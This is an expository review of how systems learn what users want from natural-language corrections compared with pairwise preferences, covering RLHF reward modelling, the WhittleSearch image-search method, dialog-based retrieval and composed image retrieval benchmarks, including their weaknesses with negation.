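# Learning what users want from natural-language corrections rather than pairwise preferences

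## What corrections and comparisons are

A system that searches a catalogue, moves a robot arm or writes text has to work out what its user wants, and the first request rarely makes that fully clear. To learn more, the system can show the user two outputs and ask which is better. The answer, given without a reason, is called a pairwise comparison. The system can also show one output and let the user give a correction, which says how the output should differ, as in "like this but smaller" or "move farther from the stove". Developers of language models have mostly trained them on comparisons. Researchers in several fields have argued that corrections reveal more about what a person wants, but how far that is true depends a good deal on how the system interprets "like this".

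A user's intent is what they want, and the system cannot observe it. Researchers model it in two ways. In image search, it is usually a target. Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2015), in *WhittleSearch*, assume that the user has in mind an image they have seen before or a rough mental picture, like a witness looking through mug shots. In robotics, intent is usually a reward function, a rule that gives every possible item a number, with higher numbers for items that suit the user better. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) use this model in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. Their items are trajectories, each the sequence of states and actions in one robot motion, and only the user knows the reward function. A search for a target ends when the target is found, but what the system learns about a reward function stays useful because the function also applies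 to items that nobody has made yet.

The reference item is the item that a correction is about. A feature is a property that differs between items and that users may care about, such as size, speed or tone. When a shopper asks for "shoes like these, but more formal", the shoes on the screen are the reference item and formality is the feature.

### How training on choices works

The standard way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how well they are likely to suit people. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly.

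*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of comparison data. Someone asked two language models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer. The record contains the question, both answers and the person's preference.

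To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand expression is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. For example, the penalty is 0.31 if the model correctly scores the Ramaphosa answer one point above the Zuma answer, and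 1.31 if it scores the Zuma answer one point higher.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the result, so the scores have no natural zero, and a winning answer may still be bad. Lambert points out that the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and often isn't correct in any absolute sense.

The last step concerns the policy, the rule or network that chooses a system's actions or words. Here the policy is the language model itself. Training raises the average reward of its answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

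$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the starting model's, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. According to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), training against a reward model improves a language model's behaviour at first but eventually leads to over-optimisation, where a higher score no longer goes with answers that people like more.

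Some of those weaknesses arise because a comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why or how strongly. The Ramaphosa answer was more up to date than its rival, but it was also longer and carried a caveat. A reward model could therefore fit this choice by favouring either long answers or correct ones. Developers can separate these explanations by collecting more comparisons, but that takes more labelling. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a comparison conveys relatively little information per label, and that reward models trained on comparisons are therefore prone to attributing preferences to the wrong cause. Developers sometimes collect more detail and then discard it. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which people marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer,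 and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss for training.

Comparisons have stayed popular because they are easy to give. Most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency than scores.

### Sixty-four lamps

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, and less if the system could have guessed the answer or if the person sometimes picks wrongly. Yang and colleagues give this limit as a main reason for letting people speak instead. Someone who comments freely chooses from many more possible remarks, so a comment can carry more than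 one bit, though any particular remark may not.

A hypothetical catalogue has 64 lamps, one for each combination of 8 sizes and 8 prices. The user wants one of them, and the system has no information about which one. It shows a lamp of size 5, and the user replies, "Like this but smaller," which leaves sizes 1 to 4. If "like this" means "at the same price", 4 lamps remain, so the reply provides four bits of information because it halves the options four times. If the price can change, 32 lamps remain (4 sizes at 8 prices), and the reply provides only one bit.

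Suppose the system had instead shown the user two lamps at the same price, one of size 4 and one of size 5, and asked which is closer to what they want. A user who picks size 4 must want one of sizes 1 to 4, which leaves 32 lamps. The correction also left 32 lamps when the price was free, so the word "smaller" gave no more information than a well-chosen comparison. The other three bits came entirely from reading "like this" as a remark about price.

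Worse pairs are easy to find, and they don't always carry less information. Suppose that one lamp has size 3 and price 6, the other has size 6 and price 3, and the user weighs a step in size and a step in price equally. If the user chooses the first lamp, about half the catalogue still remains (between 28 and 36 lamps, depending on ties), made up of the lamps whose price rank is at least as high as their size rank. The system has learned about a mixture of size and price but does not learn whether the user wants a small lamp, whereas a user giving a correction names the feature.

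### Reading "like this"

This problem arose in shopping software long before language models. *The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999) describes a catalogue system in which the user looks at an item and clicks a button such as "Less $$" or "Nicer". The system discards every item that fails the request and sorts the rest by similarity to the item on the screen. In the database version, each kind of similarity (for wine, attributes such as type, price, quality and flavour) adds a constraint to the search. If too few items match, the system drops the least important constraint and tries again, but it never drops the one that the user asked for. Given the lamp catalogue and a request for "smaller", a system of this kind would show only smaller lamps. It would look first for ones at the same price and let the price vary only if it found too few.

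Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general argument for taking "like this" seriously. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options by someone who tends to pick what leads to high reward. The probability of choosing an option $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r(c)}$, where $r(c)$ is the option's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When the options are two items and $\beta$ is one, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. When the feedback is in words, the options are all the remarks the person might have made, and the reward of a remark is the average reward of the outcomes that fit it.

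On this view, a system can also learn from what the person did not say, through pragmatic inference. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Similarly, a shopper who asks only for a smaller lamp could also have asked for a cheaper one, so their silence about price is some evidence that the price is right.

The strength of that evidence depends on why the shopper didn't mention the price. If they like the price, the narrow reading is correct. If they don't care about the price, it does no harm, since one of the 4 lamps will suit them as well as the same lamp at any other price. But the narrow reading can fail when a shopper names the most glaring fault first and means to bring up the price later. If the 8 prices are equally likely for this shopper, it rules out the lamp they want seven times in eight. Jeon and colleagues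 acknowledge more generally that nobody observes the set of remarks a person considered, and that a system that guesses this set wrongly may draw worse conclusions about the reward.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* claims in passing that pairwise preferences contain much less information than long written feedback. That seems right as a claim about how much information words can hold. But how much a system learns from the words depends on its assumptions about the speaker. In the lamp shop example, those assumptions supply three of the four bits.

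### Instructions, demonstrations, ratings and edits

Several other kinds of feedback sit close to corrections. Suppose that someone wants a letter to their landlord.

An instruction, such as "Write a short letter asking for the boiler to be fixed," comes before any output. It has no reference item, so it has to make sense by itself, whereas the correction "shorter" makes sense only once there is a draft. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same distinction between language that defines a task and language that responds to behaviour.

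In a demonstration, the person does the job themselves, by writing the letter or guiding the robot's arm through the motion. This can reveal a lot, because the person has implicitly chosen one performance out of all the possible ones. But the person must be able to do the job well, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

A rating is a score for a single output, such as two out of five for a letter. It doesn't indicate what to change, because the letter may have been too long or too rude.

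When a user edits an output by hand, the system gets an exact result to imitate but not the reason for the change. If the user deletes three sentences from a letter, the letter may have been too long, or those sentences may have been embarrassing. A correction states which feature to change but usually leaves the amount vague. For example, "smaller" could mean size 4 or size 1.

"Correction" and "critique" mean different things in different papers. Jeon and colleagues use "correction" for a physical push on a moving robot, while Kaufmann and colleagues use it for an improved version that a person supplies after the robot has acted, which is an edit. In Burke's catalogue, "critique" means a remark like "cheaper". In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, it often means just a verdict of good or bad on one piece of behaviour. In work on language models, it commonly means a written assessment,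 which may be several paragraphs long.

### What a correction can change

Suppose the landlord letter comes from a chatbot, and the user replies, "Less formal." The chatbot can rewrite only that letter, or it can also update its model of this user and write their next letter less formally from the start. The company that runs the chatbot can also train it on this remark and many others, which may make its letters less formal for everyone.

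Research on robots has used corrections mainly to change the robot's current motion and to learn about the individual user. Jeon and colleagues argue that when a person pushes a robot away, the push should change what the robot is doing and also inform it about the person's preferences more generally. Yang and colleagues use spoken-style remarks for both purposes, with one procedure that improves the motion being shown and another that learns the user's reward function. Burke planned to look beyond the individual shopper by having the catalogue system log its users' requests, so that a shop's owners could see where many customers asked for the same change and found nothing.

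Misreading a correction does more harm the more widely the system applies it. If the user meant "less formal" only for this landlord, a bad rewrite takes one more remark to fix, a bad update to the user's profile makes letters to the bank too informal, and bad training data affects people who never complained. A correction's scope is the set of later situations to which the user means it to apply, and users rarely state it.

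Research on corrections developed largely separately in image search, robotics and language-model training. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) traces the idea in recommender systems from FindMe, the research line behind Burke's catalogue, to later systems for films and music. Kovashka and colleagues place their work among earlier methods for image search and object recognition. They object that when a user marks one image as more relevant than another, the system never learns in what way. In language-model training, Lambert describes written feedback as a richer signal that requires more complicated data collection, and lists it among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. Yang and colleagues, writing nine years after Kovashka and colleagues, make much the same objection to comparisons. Their review of earlier work covers robots and language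 models but not image search.

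## Image search by "more" and "less": WhittleSearch

WhittleSearch lets a user refine image search results by choosing a reference image and asking for more, less or the same amount of a feature. Kovashka and colleagues first published it in 2012 and gave a fuller account in 2015. A shopper who has searched for "black shoes" might ask for "shoes like these, but more formal". The system then re-ranks the whole catalogue and shows the new top results, and the shopper can add remarks of the same form until the results are close enough to what they have in mind.

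### Giving every shoe a formality score

To act on "more formal", the system needs to know how formal each shoe looks. Kovashka and colleagues started by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, two shoes at a time and asking which was more formal, or whether they were equally so. Up to five workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which most of them agreed. Unlike the pairwise comparisons used to train language models, these judgements are about a named feature, not which shoe is better.

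Workers gave somewhat more consistent answers when they compared pairs of images than when they rated single images from 1 to 3. The majority answers from two halves of the group differed 17% of the time for pairs and 22% of the time for single images.

The system then learns a ranking function for each feature. It describes an image by a list of numbers, $x$, that record colour and texture, and multiplies each number by a learned weight:

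$$a_m(I) = w_m \cdot x$$

Here $a_m(I)$ is the predicted strength of feature $m$ in image $I$. The weights are trained to give the shoe that people called more formal a higher score, by a clear margin, in as many pairs as possible. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) call a feature measured this way a relative attribute, as opposed to a label that an image either has or lacks.

The scores are rough. Kovashka and Grauman (2013), in *Attribute Pivots for Guiding Relevance Feedback in Image Search*, report that ranking functions trained on about 200 pairs agreed with 75% of human comparisons not used in training. A shoe whose score conflicts with a user's remark may therefore still be the one the user wants.

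### Two remarks about one shoe

WhittleSearch allows for these errors by using probabilities. The probability that image $I$ has more of feature $m$ than reference image $R$ is

$$P(A_m(I) > A_m(R)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha_m (a_m(I) - a_m(R)) + \beta_m}}$$

where $A_m$ is the true strength of the feature, as people would see it, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are constants fitted to the human judgements. With $\alpha_m = -1$ and $\beta_m = 0$, this is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, applied to amounts of one feature instead of rewards. The probability for "less" is one minus this value, and a similar formula for "equally" gives its highest value when the two scores match. To get the probability that an image suits the user, the system multiplies the probabilities for all the remarks so far.

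Suppose a shopper points at a brown lace-up and says "more formal than this" and "less shiny than this". The table shows four hypothetical candidates, using the simple constants above. Scores are relative to the lace-up.

| Shoe | Formality | Shine | P(more formal) | P(less shiny) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown brogue | +2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Suede ankle boot | −0.5 | −3 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
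| Patent pump | +4 | +1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Black suede stiletto | +6 | −6 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The ankle boot narrowly fails the first remark but remains a candidate because its formality score could easily be half a point too low. The 2012 version only counted how many remarks each image satisfied, so it would have ranked the boot and the pump equally.

The stiletto ranks first even if the shopper wanted the brogue. The calculation doesn't reward similarity to the lace-up, because Kovashka and colleagues assume that a user who doesn't mention a feature tells the system nothing about it. This is the wide reading of "like this", under which "smaller" gave only one bit in the lamp catalogue. The shopper has to supply the rest in further remarks. If they add "lower at the heel than this stiletto", the stiletto's score halves to 0.50, because an image compared with itself has an even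 chance of satisfying the remark. A brogue whose heel scores four points lower ends up with 0.63 and ranks first.

Multiplication also assumes that the remarks are independent. In the shoe data, "sporty" and "feminine" are near-opposites, so a user who asks for "less sporty" and then "more feminine" has largely repeated themselves, but the system counts both remarks in full.

### Questions about the middle image

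In the active variant, the system chooses both the feature and the reference image. It asks, for example, "Are the shoes you want more, less or equally pointy compared with these?" With three possible answers, each reply gives at most 1.6 bits. The user also no longer reveals which feature matters to them by choosing what to mention.

For each feature, the system sorts the catalogue and finds the median image, which has half the catalogue on either side. With ten features there are ten possible questions. The system picks the one that it expects to leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy:

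$$H = -\sum_i \left[\, p_i \log_2 p_i + (1 - p_i) \log_2 (1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

In this sum, $p_i$ is the probability that image $i$ suits the user. An image adds one bit when that probability is 0.5 and almost nothing when it is close to 0 or 1. The system calculates the entropy after each possible answer and weights each result by how likely that answer is, using the current top-ranked image as a stand-in for the target. If the user answers "more", the next question about that feature is about the median of the upper half. If the user answers "equally", the system stops asking about that feature.

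Kovashka and Grauman found that a simpler method, discarding the half of the images that doesn't match each answer, eliminated the target in about 93% of searches. This isn't surprising given the quality of the scores. If each comparison has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, only about 6% of targets remain after ten comparisons.

With simulated answers, the active variant took 12 rounds on average to bring the target into the top 40 of 14,658 shoes. Halving the candidates exactly each round would take nine. Asking about a random feature of the current top-ranked shoe took 21.

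Users can still do better by choosing their own remarks than by answering the system's questions. Kovashka and colleagues gave each of 20 shoe searches to five workers, who tried both methods for five rounds. The questions took less time, but the workers' own remarks led to slightly better final rankings. The workers were more confident in their own remarks, probably because they tended to pick obvious differences. An obvious remark may reveal little, though, since most shoes are "less long on the leg" than a boot. The researchers expect free choice to work best for careful users who spot a distinctive feature that the system hasn't asked about, especially when the system's scores for that feature differ from what people see. It also suits people who are browsing without an exact target.

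A bad score can especially mislead the active variant by making a useless question look informative. In *Confidence and Diversity for Active Selection of Feedback in Image Retrieval*, Modi and Kovashka multiply the expected entropy of each question by the error rate of its feature's ranking function, which steers the system towards features it can measure. This improved results on all three kinds of image they tried, and discouraging repetitive questions improved them further.

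Murrugarra-Llerena and Kovashka (2018), in *Image Retrieval with Mixed Initiative and Multimodal Feedback*, compared the two approaches in 88 live shoe searches, using a simpler system for choosing questions, which went through the features in turn. After ten rounds, user-chosen remarks had placed the target above 79.4% of the catalogue, against 76.6% for system-chosen questions. But each remark took 31 seconds and each answer took 9, so ten rounds lasted about five minutes with remarks and a minute and a half with questions. In their simulations, user-chosen remarks were strongest in the early rounds, whereas Kovashka and colleagues had expected the system's questions to help most at the start. However, the simulated users had unusual help, because they knew how many images each possible remark would leave and chose the one that left the fewest.

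### Tests against "relevant" and "irrelevant"

The main tests of WhittleSearch used 14,658 shoe images, 772 photographs of eight public figures and 2,688 outdoor scenes. For each search, the researchers chose a random target image and measured how well the results matched it after feedback. Human participants could see the target, so the tests didn't cover people searching from a vague memory.

The comparison method was binary relevance feedback, in which the user marks images as relevant or irrelevant, in this case as "similar to the target" or "dissimilar from the target". A classifier learned to separate the two groups and then ranked the whole catalogue. For these tests, WhittleSearch used the earlier method of counting satisfied remarks, so the results don't measure the benefit of multiplying probabilities.

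Most of the feedback came from simulated users. A program picked a feature and a highly ranked image at random, compared that image's score with the target's, and produced the matching remark. It generated labels for the rival method from distances between images. In 50 simulated searches, WhittleSearch had a clear advantage on shoes and scenes and a slight one on faces. Kovashka and colleagues suspect the advantage on faces was slight because that collection falls into sharp categories. It has only eight people in 772 photographs, so marking another picture of the same person as similar is very effective.

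A second simulation fits that explanation. It compared using reference images that were all close to the target with using an even mix of close and distant ones. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how well the top 50 results match a ranking by similarity to the target, based on human judgements.

| Images | Reference images | "More" and "less" remarks | Similar or dissimilar labels |
|---|---|---|---|
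| Shoes | Close | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Shoes | Mixed | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Scenes | Close | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Scenes | Mixed | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Faces | Close | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Faces | Mixed | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Labels worked much better when the classifier had both good and bad examples, and they then beat remarks on faces. Remarks worked about as well when the user saw only images close to the target, as happens near the end of a search.

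The simulations made both methods look better than they would with real users. The simulated remarks came from the same scores that WhittleSearch used for ranking, but real people disagreed with those scores on 23% of test pairs for shoes, 30% for faces and 33% for scenes. The simulated labels came from the same image measurements that the classifier used.

The researchers also ran 16 searches per collection with feedback from real workers, giving each method eight remarks or labels. They combined several workers' answers by majority vote and used the answers workers were surest of. WhittleSearch did better on shoes and faces but about equally well on scenes, perhaps because people find "amount of perspective" harder to judge than shininess. Its clear advantage on scenes therefore appeared only with simulated users. On shoes, it did better with both real and simulated feedback, and also when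 the search began with keywords.

None of these studies tested corrections against pairwise comparisons, because a relevance label applies to only one image. In a large catalogue, labels probably carry less information than well-chosen comparisons, since most shoes are unlike the target and the system would already have predicted "dissimilar". Kovashka and colleagues did ask workers which of two images was more like a third, 750 times for each collection, but used the answers only to build the similarity ranking for scoring the results.

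### Missing words and disputed words

Users can comment only on features for which the system has a ranking function. The shoe version has ten, including "open", "shiny" and "covered with ornaments", so a shopper cannot comment on buckles or laces. In one face search, WhittleSearch returned people who fitted every comment but were not the right person, while a search using relevance labels found the right one. Kovashka and colleagues built a hybrid that accepts both kinds of feedback for such cases. Later systems accept free-form requests, and a user study of one used WhittleSearch as its baseline.

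WhittleSearch also assumes that everyone judges a feature the same way. In *Attribute Adaptation for Personalized Image Search*, Kovashka and Grauman found a shoe that five people called formal and five others called not formal, all of them confidently. If the general formality score matches the opinion the user disagrees with, asking for "more formal" pushes the shoe they want down the list.

Their remedy is to start from the general ranking function and adjust it to the individual. Kovashka and Grauman report in *Interactive Image Search with Attribute-based Guidance and Personalization* that 12 to 40 judgements from one user were enough to make the adapted scores much more accurate for that user than the general ones. The system can also get training data from apparent contradictions. If no image satisfies all of a user's remarks, it treats this as a sign that its scores are wrong for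 this person, reverses the order of the two reference images involved and retrains on the reversed pair. Kovashka and Grauman (2015) model groups of users rather than individuals, where each group uses the same word in a different visual sense.

### The remark the user did not make

WhittleSearch takes remarks literally. Suppose a witness looking through mug shots says the suspect was "less chubby than B", and A, who is thinner than B, is also on the screen. *Implied Feedback* (Parikh and Grauman, 2013) argues that a police officer would infer that the suspect is not thinner than A, because otherwise the witness would have said "less chubby than A", which is more specific. Parikh and Grauman set out to learn this form of pragmatic inference from data.

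They showed people a target and eight random reference images and asked for a clue that would help a partner guess the target. About 60 people supplied some 1,200 clues for each of three image collections. The researchers described every clue by 31 measurements that depend on what the person could have said as well as on what they did say. One of them, before taking a logarithm, is

$$\frac{|t - p^*|}{|p^+ - p^*|}$$

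where $t$ is the candidate's score on the named feature, $p^*$ is the chosen reference image's score and $p^+$ is the score of the next reference image in the direction of the remark. If a user asks for something shinier than a shoe with a score of 2, and the next shiniest shoe on the screen has a score of 4, a candidate at 3 gets 0.5 and a candidate at 8 gets 3. A value below one means that the candidate lies between the two reference images. Other measurements test whether the user meant "like this one in every other respect", which WhittleSearch leaves out. Training finds weights for all 31 that rank the true target above other images.

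After a single remark, the learned model ranked targets higher than the literal method on all three collections. On shoes the gain was as much as 10 percentile points, or 100 places in a catalogue of 1,000. In one search for a shoe "more shiny than" a reference, the model moved the target from 953rd to 93rd. The user had passed over shinier shoes on the screen, so the target was probably only a little shinier than the one they chose. The model also helped when the researchers trained it on one collection and tested it on another. With "like this" and "not like this" labels, it improved most results but made some worse.

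It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the unspoken alternatives. The literal method in this experiment put the shiniest shoes first whenever a user asked for "shinier", which would be wrong for most targets. A model could improve on it just by learning that people usually want a moderate change, without considering which other shoes were on the screen. Some of the 31 measurements capture that simpler rule, and Parikh and Grauman did not report separate results for the two explanations.

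## Image search with free-form requests

In *Dialog-based Interactive Image Retrieval*, Guo, Rennie and colleagues (2018) let users write whatever they liked instead of choosing from WhittleSearch's fixed list of features. To find out how people describe the difference between two shoes, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a customer talking to a shop assistant and complete a sentence that began "Unlike the provided image, the ones I want". Removing faulty answers left 10,751 remarks, one for each pair of shoes.

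Most remarks were four to eight words long, but nearly two-thirds combined several points, as in "is more athletic and is white". WhittleSearch could not express many of these remarks, such as one that told two flat white clogs apart by the holes on the top. When two shoes were very different, workers often ignored the shoe offered and described the one they wanted, so not every remark was a correction.

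A search system needs far more training conversations than people can cheaply supply, so Guo and colleagues used the remarks to train a simulated user, a neural network that receives the target and the shoe on the screen and writes a remark about how they differ. The network doesn't use its earlier remarks when writing a new one, and human raters found its remarks less accurate than people's.

The search system turns the shoe on the screen and the user's remark into a list of 256 numbers, combines it with a summary of the earlier rounds, and shows the catalogue shoe whose own numbers are closest to the result. Guo and colleagues first trained the system to bring this result closer to the target shoe than to a random one. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward in each round equal to the target's percentile, the share of the catalogue ranked below it. For each shoe the system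 might show next, they simulated the rest of the conversation with the simulated user, then trained the system to favour the shoe that led to the highest total reward. The system can therefore learn to show a shoe that will draw a useful reply, even if another shoe looks more like the target.

The researchers tested this system with real users, collecting 50 five-round conversations with it and 50 with WhittleSearch. The target's average percentile was 89.9% with free-form remarks and 70.3% with WhittleSearch. In the test catalogue of 4,658 shoes, an average of about 470 shoes ranked above the target with free-form remarks and about 1,380 with WhittleSearch.

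Language accounts for only part of the gap, because the new system also replaced WhittleSearch's ten feature scores with much richer image measurements from a deep neural network. Guo and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with simulated users by training their own system on remarks like "more shiny" instead of free-form ones. Free-form remarks still worked better, even when the simpler remarks covered all ten features at once. But the system did much better with simulated users than with real ones. The target reached the 98th percentile after two rounds with simulated users, but had not reached it after five rounds with real users.

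The system also lost earlier remarks. One user asked for yellow accents, got them in the next round, and then saw them disappear. Rare words such as "slouchy" had little effect.

### A picture and a sentence in one query

Much of the later research studies a single round of such a conversation. In composed image retrieval, the query is a reference image plus a text describing the desired change, and the system has to find the target image in a large collection. Developers usually train these systems on triplets of a reference image, a text and a target image.

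The system turns the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and does the same for every image in the collection. It then ranks the images by their cosine similarity to the query, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the system can compute the image vectors in advance, each search needs only one new vector. Recent systems often produce the vectors with a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text.

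Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval*, use a standard training method that pulls each query towards its own target and away from the targets of other queries. The penalty for query $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between query $i$ and the target of query $j$, and $T$ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability of picking the right target from the group. With only two images, it is the Bradley–Terry formula with similarity divided by $T$ as the reward. If the right image has a similarity of 0.6, the wrong one has 0.5 and $T$ is 0.05, the right image gets a probability of 88%.

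Burke's catalogue tried to keep unmentioned features the same, and WhittleSearch ignored them. A composed retrieval system learns what "like this" means from the triplets, not from a fixed rule. If the people who wrote "in red" mostly meant the same dress in another colour, the system learns to keep the cut.

Moon and colleagues try to improve this step with FactEmbed, a system that adds eight extra vectors to the query. These are trained to predict the details of the target image from the reference image and the text, with only a very coarse layout of the target to help. The vectors then contribute to the final query vector and help re-rank the top 100 images. On CIRR, a benchmark of everyday photographs, FactEmbed ranked the target first for 56.6% of queries. The same multimodal model scored 52.0% with standard training and 53.7% when the researchers' additional training texts were included,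 so most of the improvement came from the new method.

FactEmbed did considerably better, at 69.0%, on a cleaned version of CIRR in which other researchers had rewritten ambiguous requests.

### Requests that fit many images

Many benchmarks count only one image as correct, even if dozens fit the request. In the catalogue of 64 lamps, "like this but smaller" fits 32 lamps if the price can change. A system that returns one of them at random follows the request but has only a 1 in 32 chance of being marked correct.

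Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, checked four benchmarks for this problem and for the opposite one, where a request is so specific that the reference image is unnecessary. They ran eleven retrieval models on each query with the image and text together, with the text alone, and with the image alone. They counted a query as solvable from one input if any model ranked the target in its top ten using only that input.

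On CIRR, 83.6% of queries could be solved from the image alone or the text alone, and the text was enough for about three-quarters. For example, one CIRR text reads "Show three bottles of soft drink", which works as an ordinary search phrase. A high score on CIRR is therefore weak evidence that a system can interpret a correction. On FashionIQ, a clothing benchmark, 32.2% of queries could be solved from one input alone. These percentages count a query as solved if any of eleven models solved it. The best single model solved 64.4% of CIRR queries from one input alone.

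The researchers then had people check 4,741 of the remaining queries, and only 1,689 were well formed. Most of the others were too broad, with at least ten images fitting the request. One strong model's top-ten success rate was 24.1% on the well-formed CIRR queries, compared with 70.1% on the full benchmark. Much of that drop comes from the selection, since the researchers had removed every query that any model could solve from the picture or the words alone. But the result still shows that the models often fail when they need both.

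### "Without" and "three"

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sanity Check on Composed Image Retrieval*, also found that many benchmark queries fit several images, and built a test to avoid this. Given an image's caption, a language model wrote a requested change and a caption for the changed image. An image generator then produced the reference and target images from the two captions, using the same random starting point so that they would differ in little besides the requested change. For each pair, the researchers also made a decoy that resembled the target or matched only part of the request. The test has 1,200 cases, 200 for each of six kinds of request. The table shows the best result among eleven systems.

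| Kind of request | Target ranked first |
|---|---|
| Change one thing into another | 77.0% |
| Long instruction with several changes | 72.0% |
| Add something | 70.0% |
| Change the background | 61.5% |
| Change the number of objects | 58.5% |
| Remove something (negation) | 17.5% |

Negation matters for corrections because people often say what they don't want. One remark about shoes collected by Guo and colleagues reads "alligator, not snake print". *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) treats such requests as "X without Y" and identifies images that show both X and Y as the hardest to rule out. These images contain everything the text mentions. Attimonelli and colleagues cite earlier findings that models for matching images with text often treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, in which case "remove the ball" looks much like "add a ball". The reference image adds to the confusion because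 it also shows the ball.

Unlike most of the others, the system with the best negation score describes the reference image in words, has a language model edit the description, and searches with the edited text. An edited description such as "a dog on a beach" no longer mentions the unwanted ball, which may explain the higher score. The system still failed more than four times in five.

To check whether their generated images had caused the problem, Liu and colleagues picked out the negation requests in CIRR, which uses real photographs. One system ranked the target first for 31.5% of these, against 55.4% of all CIRR queries. On the generated images, the same system scored 9.5% for negation and 50.1% overall. Negation is therefore difficult with real photographs too, but it looks worse in the controlled test than on an ordinary benchmark. All eleven systems date from 2023 or 2024, and newer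 ones built on multimodal language models may do better.

According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all existing remedies involve further training CLIP, a widely used image-text model, on artificial captions that contain negations. One dataset of such captions has 12 million image-caption pairs. *Know-Thy-Not* proposes a method that requires no further training.

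Retrieval models can also do poorly on requests with several parts, despite the good score for long instructions in the table. In *TEMA*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote FashionIQ requests to name more of the differences between the two garments. Models trained on the original short requests did markedly worse on the longer ones, even though the longer ones contained more information about the target. Li and colleagues suggest that the models focus on the most obvious change and miss others, or fail to connect several phrases with the same part of a garment. If so, a shopper who lists everything wrong with a dress may get worse results than one who names a single fault.

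### What further rounds add

When a search fails, the user can correct the new result and search again. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated user. If the target isn't ranked first, the top-ranked image becomes the next reference image. One model describes this image and the target, and a language model uses the two descriptions to write the next request. The search system averages the query vectors from all rounds and ranks the collection again.

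On CIRR, the best system had ranked the target first at least once in 56% of searches after one round, 84% after three and 91% after five. If only the latest ranking counts, the figures are 83% after three rounds and 89% after five. A much weaker system started at 23% and took five rounds to reach 57%, about the level the best system reached after one.

The improvement depended on the user giving new information. In one system, the target's average rank worsened from 6.2 to 9.6 over five rounds when the simulated user repeated its first request while the reference image changed. With a new remark each round, the average rank improved to 1.5.

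The simulated user has an advantage over most shoppers because it works from a description of the actual target. On CIRR it also writes about 30 words at a time. Liu and colleagues compared it with real people on 50 difficult searches from each of three benchmarks, but the people could see the target too, as in the tests of WhittleSearch. On FashionIQ, the target started at an average rank of about 2,400 and rose by roughly 2,000 places with either kind of user. People wrote shorter remarks, which sometimes worked less well. The researchers had chosen searches that had gone badly, so almost any sensible remark could help a lot.

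Datasets of longer conversations have similar limits. An earlier one, Multi-turn FashionIQ, joined separate requests end to end, so a search for a black dress might include the remark "has a multi color". Takeda, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLED*, built 22,608 search sessions that are more coherent by having a language model write every remark after the first. The remarks average 19 words, compared with 5 in FashionIQ and 11 in the general photograph benchmarks. They also discarded any session in which the target fell more than 30 places in the ranking from one round to the next. This makes the sessions orderly but removes the cases where a correction sends the search badly off course.

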